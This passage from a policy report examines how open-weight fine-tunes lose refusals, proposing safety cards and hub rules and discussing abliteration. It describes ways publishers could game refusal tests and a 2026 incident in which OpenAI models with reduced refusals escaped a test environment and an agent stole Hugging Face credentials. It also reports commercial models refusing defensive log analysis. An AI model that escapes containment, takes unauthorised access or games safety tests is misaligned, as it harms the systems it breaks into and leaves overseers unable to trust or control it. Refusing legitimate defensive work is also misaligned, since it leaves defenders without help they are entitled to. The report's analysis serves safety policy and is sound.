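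A license that forbids harmful uses may not count as free and open-source under this exemption, so a developer who adds such restrictions could have more paperwork than one who allows all uses. That may be another reason for developers to prefer Apache 2.0.

The Act requires providers to disclose any acceptable use policy that applies to their model, both to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the model. According to Klyman, the Act does not require providers to enforce the policy or restrict any particular use.

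### US and state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose safety risks. According to Chae and colleagues, it mainly concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 20 million times as many as the DPO run in the example used. Ordinary fine-tuners of small open models are far outside its scope.

At the federal level, Klyman describes only voluntary commitments, in which leading AI companies promised the White House to report their models' limitations and appropriate uses. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tune has made no such promise. General laws on fraud, negligence or assisting a crime could apply to a publisher, but they don't set a minimum refusal rate or require a test before upload.

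## A proposed safety card, and the arguments over a required minimum

Hubs, licenses and the law largely let publishers decide whether to test a fine-tune's refusals. Chae and colleagues want developers to voluntarily adopt a standard safety card for open-weight models and a license with a use policy. A hub could also set a required minimum, ranging from a one-line tag to a ban. The least burdensome measure that would detect lost refusals, whatever their cause, is to publish the fine-tune's test result beside the parent model's. For a small model, the test takes an afternoon and costs a few dollars.

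### What the card asks

The safety card has eight parts. The first covers the model's type, size, intended uses and access to tools such as a web browser.

The second part, on heritage, covers much more than Hugging Face's optional line for the parent model. Publishers would list the exact parent and version, any merging, and any other model that influenced the new one by writing training examples or rating answers. They would also state whether that influence extended to refusals. Zephyr's publisher would have had to name GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as well as Mistral.

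The third part lists the stages of alignment, with a yes or no for each. One stage is "Safety-specific tuning", and an honest "no" there would reveal most cases of omission.

The fourth part records how the model behaved in testing. Publishers describe how the model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrased ones, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks. They also give the size of the test, the judge and the date. Checkboxes cover medical and legal advice, self-harm and child safety.

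Benchmark scores are the fifth part and are optional, because Chae and colleagues put "provenance over benchmarks". The last three parts are a description of known failures and untested areas, a notice to anyone who modifies the model, and links to the license and use policy.

For small fine-tunes, testing should probably take priority over documentation. The card for Aegis-SFT-DPO documented its safety data, but only a test could show how far the model fell short of Meta's instruct model.

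The card has other weaknesses. It has no field for over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would look excellent. An empty box beside "Refuses suicide method requests" could mean that the model failed or that nobody tested it, unless the publisher also fills in a separate line about testing. The card also has a field for the most effective way of bypassing the model's safeguards, which a sensible publisher would leave blank.

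### A card for an invented fine-tune

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter instruct model on 20,000 harmless tutoring conversations, then tests the original and the fine-tuned version on HarmBench's 321 harmful requests and XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The entries and times below are invented.

| Part of the card | What the publisher writes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and use | Chat model, 7B, no tools, for homework help | 10 min |
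| 2. Heritage | Names the instruct parent; a larger open model wrote all 20,000 conversations | 20 min |
| 3. Alignment | Supervised fine-tuning: yes. Safety-specific tuning: no | 15 min |
| 4. Observed behavior | Answers 31% of direct harmful requests (parent: 6%). Role-play, escalation and jailbreaks: not tested | 90 min |
| 5. Benchmarks | Refuses 4% of safe prompts (parent: 9%) | Included above |
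| 6. Known gaps | Tested in English only | 15 min |
| 7. Notice to later publishers | Standard text | None |
| 8. Related documents | Apache 2.0, no use policy | 10 min |

A school looking for a tutor would learn from the card that this model answers about five times as many harmful requests as its parent model. The school could then add a filter, ask for a version trained with safety data, or use the parent model. The heritage entry and the "no" under safety tuning also suggest that fine-tuning eroded the parent's safety behavior.

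The work takes two hours and 40 minutes, more than half of it spent running the tests and reading a sample of the answers. Computing costs about $2 at the price per GPU-hour used earlier for Ai2's data. Three runs of 571 prompts on two models produce 3,426 answers, or about 1.7 million tokens if each answer has 500. A graphics card that generates 1,000 tokens a second would need about half an hour. If loading the models and judging the answers takes another half hour, the total is one hour of GPU time.

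This publisher left many fields blank. The full template has well over 100 boxes and blanks, and testing for jailbreaks and escalation would add hours of work.

### The notice and the revised license

According to the card's notice, safety results apply "only to this specific release", and anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. The notice recommends a new evaluation after any fine-tuning, or at least a spot check of key scenarios.

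A spot check can easily miss erosion. If a model answers 16% of harmful requests, as Qi and colleagues' Llama model did after training on Alpaca, the chance that it refuses all of ten test requests is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%.

The word "must" also has no legal force on a model card, because Chae and colleagues leave legal duties to the license. Their revision of Apache 2.0 replaces software terms with "Model" and "Output" and counts fine-tunes and merges as derivatives. Anyone who publishes a derivative has to pass on the license and state in a model card that they changed the model. The license attaches Meta's use policy for Llama 4 and allows a developer to end the license immediately for a material breach.

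This license would forbid stripping but allow omission and erosion, on the natural reading of Meta's policy. It would at least require every derivative to have a model card, but not a new safety test or a completed safety card, so a publisher could comply by writing "I changed this model." One more condition on redistribution would fix that.

The revised license would apply only to models whose developers adopt it. Apache's grant of rights is irrevocable, so models already released under it would keep their current terms. Enforcement against hobbyists would also remain doubtful. Chae and colleagues concede much of this and would also rely on other pressures, such as requiring people to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, community reports, and removal by hubs.

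### Five possible minimums

Hubs are better placed than licenses to require a minimum, because every publisher has to upload through them. The options below are ordered from least to most burdensome.

| Minimum | Who acts | What it catches | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag: "refusals reduced" or "refusals not tested" | Publisher, with a default set by the hub | Stripping, if admitted; omission and erosion only as "not tested" | Claim to have tested |
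| A statement of training data | Publisher | Omission, and stripping done by training | Describe the data vaguely |
| A standard test result beside the parent's | Publisher, hub or outside tester | All three | Invent the result or train on the test |
| Gated access | Publisher or hub | Only models that a label or test has identified | Upload a copy without the gate |
| Refusal to host | Hub | Only models that a label or test has identified | Rename the model or use another host |

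A hub can't use gates or removals to detect models that lack safety behavior, and if it relies on publishers' own descriptions, it will restrict the publishers who are candid. It would therefore make sense to require some form of disclosure before gating or removing models.

### Tags, and whether they advertise

A tag takes seconds to add. It would work best if every new language model were tagged "refusals not tested" until its publisher changed the tag, because readers would then be less likely to assume that a model is safe when its publisher has said nothing. A publisher who had deliberately removed the refusals would choose "refusals reduced". One who had weakened them by accident would leave the default, which would be accurate and would warn readers not to rely on the parent model's results.

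One objection is that such a tag would help people find uncensored models, which are already in demand. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had labeled with terms such as "uncensored", and 22 million downloads of those models in 30 days.

But those publishers had labeled the models themselves, to attract users. People who want an uncensored model can already search for that word, so an official tag would add little for them and would mainly inform everyone else. The objection is stronger for capable models that lost their refusals by accident, because nobody currently advertises them. A hub could reduce the problem by showing the tag on the model's page but leaving it out of search filters.

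### Statements of training data

A useful statement would name the datasets and record whether they contain refusals and whether the publisher filtered any out. This would work well for identifying models whose training omitted safety behavior. For example, training a base model on helpfulness-only data produces a chat model that rarely refuses, and a reader who knows the terms could tell that from two lines on a card.

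A requirement to declare only training data would miss the erosion of safety behavior caused by harmless data. Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost most of its refusals after training on 100 ordinary examples, and an accurate description of those examples would have reassured readers. Publishers who edit a model's weights directly may have no training data to declare.

Publishers might also comply in form only. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research finding that mandated disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone and crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. That is true of a developer choosing a model for an app, but the app's users may never see the card, so any benefit to them depends on what the developer does with it. Chae and colleagues also sensibly recommend keeping the required list short, but their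 own template is long.

### A test result beside the parent's

A standard test is useful because it works however the refusals disappeared. The result should include the fine-tune's own harmful compliance rate as well as the change from its parent, because the change alone can hide omitted safety behavior. Suppose a base model answers 52% of harmful requests and a chat model trained on it answers 50%. The chat model looks like a slight improvement on its parent, but it answers far more harmful requests than the original developer's instruct model, which might answer 10%.

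The burden is small for a hobbyist publishing one model but much heavier for accounts that upload in bulk. The most active account in Sokhansanj's survey hosted 1,593 repositories, and at two hours and 40 minutes each, the cards would take more than 4,000 hours. Most of that work would be pointless if the account only compresses other people's models, since compression made little difference to compliance in Lin and colleagues' tests. A hub could let a compressed copy link to its parent's result. It could also require more from publishers whose models can do more damage. Under tiers like those Chae and colleagues suggest, a derivative of GLM-5.3 would face stricter requirements than a small homework tutor.

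False reports are the harder problem. A publisher can make up a number, train on the test questions, or run the test with a system prompt that tells the model to refuse. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure becomes harder when the card, use policy and license have to agree. This argument seems weak, because a dishonest publisher can make all three agree. They also suggest outside audits, verification by hubs and community testing, which are much better answers.

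Hugging Face could probably afford to run the test itself. Testing a small model once would cost about 50 cents if it took 15 minutes of GPU time. Erfan and colleagues found 97,940 models of all kinds with more than 100 downloads, so testing each of them once at that price would cost about $49,000. Very large models would cost far more to test, but many of the 97,940 are image or speech models that don't need the test. Keeping some of the questions private and replacing them regularly would limit cheating.

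It would help to report test results at the time of upload, because a bad result that appears a month later can warn only later visitors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million monthly downloads. OpenAI could take back the update but has no reliable way to stop people from using copies of the open model.

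### Gates and research

A gate makes a model somewhat harder to download and creates a record of downloads, and the hub could ask for proof of identity for especially dangerous models. However, the gate does not control copies on other accounts. Casper and colleagues also note that when models are modified and redistributed many times, often across several countries, it is hard to say who is accountable for harm.

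Researchers are the people most likely to have to wait for access, because studying why models refuse often requires comparing the original model with a version that doesn't. Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty by giving researchers "explicit boundaries and safe harbors". However, the Llama 4 policy they attach has no research exemption, so their reply works only if they write the safe harbor into the license.

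Andrew Arditi is understandably torn about whether hubs should allow uncensored models. According to Stokel-Walker, he and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. The finding advanced the study of refusals but also provided a basis for abliteration.

### Refusing to host

A hub that wants to exclude unsafe fine-tunes needs a rule for identifying them. A limit on how often a model answers harmful requests would be clear, but it would also exclude base models, many of which answer about half of such requests. Developers need base models to build new models, including safer assistants. A rule based on a model's purpose would avoid this problem, but a publisher could comply by renaming the model.

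The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, takes a position close to the second rule. According to Michigan Public, the report notes that hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes" and recommends that developers evaluate potential harm before release. It also acknowledges that features useful in medicine or research can be used to cause harm, and that legitimate and malicious uses are hard to tell apart once the weights are public.

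Alan Woodward, whose main worry is mass distribution, told Stokel-Walker that an open collection of these models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He called for conversations with Hugging Face, but not for a ban. He sees a gap between downloading a finished model and removing the refusals oneself, but that gap has narrowed, at least for small models. Michigan Public reports that software can now remove a model's refusals in a few minutes, without the expertise this once took. The largest models still need expensive hardware, so refusing to host those would make more difference.

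Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one such program, objects on political grounds. He thinks that a "very small set of entities" decides what models may output, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". This is a reasonable objection to any rule that lets a few companies decide what everybody else may download. It is a much weaker objection to disclosure, because publishing a compliance rate doesn't take a model away from anyone. Weidmann's argument is also stronger for political speech or fiction than for ransomware, where wider access gives attackers power over innocent people.

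Weidmann is already preparing to keep his software available if hubs remove abliterated models, which supports the objection that publishers would move elsewhere. Some publishers have their own distribution channels. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), describes a start-up called Abliteration that offers a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for offensive cyber work and security testing. The company blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. One critic, the investor Ejaaz Amahadeen, warned of a gray market in jailbroken models. The US government's voluntary framework for safety checks before release does not cover open models, so the start-up wouldn't face those checks.

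Removing a model from a hub can still help when the model moves elsewhere, because an obscure site presumably reaches fewer casual users. A company selling access to its own service can also block some requests, as Abliteration does. But a hub that removes a model can no longer show a warning or a test result beside it. Removal therefore suits a few extremely capable models better than thousands of small ones.

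### The July 2026 breach

People on the permissive side of this argument often cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent got into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend.

The security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that usually takes days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials from leaving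 the company.

The political response was quick. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, who argued that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not be limited on tasks Chinese ones handle. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue said open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", though Forlini notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face was more cautious, stating that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

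The episode is good evidence that over-refusal can hurt defenders at a bad moment, and that a security team should have a capable model ready on its own hardware. It is weak evidence for stripping refusals, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, which all five minimums would have left available. The blocks may also have come from filters around the commercial models, and if so, they are weak evidence about refusals trained into the weights.

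Trusted-access programs are another remedy for defenders. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its program for cybersecurity after the attack. Such a program can give known defenders abilities that are not open to everyone, but it does not help a small company that first applies during a break-in.

OpenAI had been running the attacking models with reduced cyber refusals to measure their hacking skills when the models escaped their test environment and went looking for the answers. The incident is a warning about giving capable agents fewer refusals, even for a legitimate purpose. But nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether ordinary training to refuse harmful requests would have stopped them. The containment failure matters more here than anything a model card could disclose.

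The proposed safety card has no place to report how often a model refuses legitimate defensive work, such as reading an attack log. That rate would be the most useful number for a security team choosing a model in advance.
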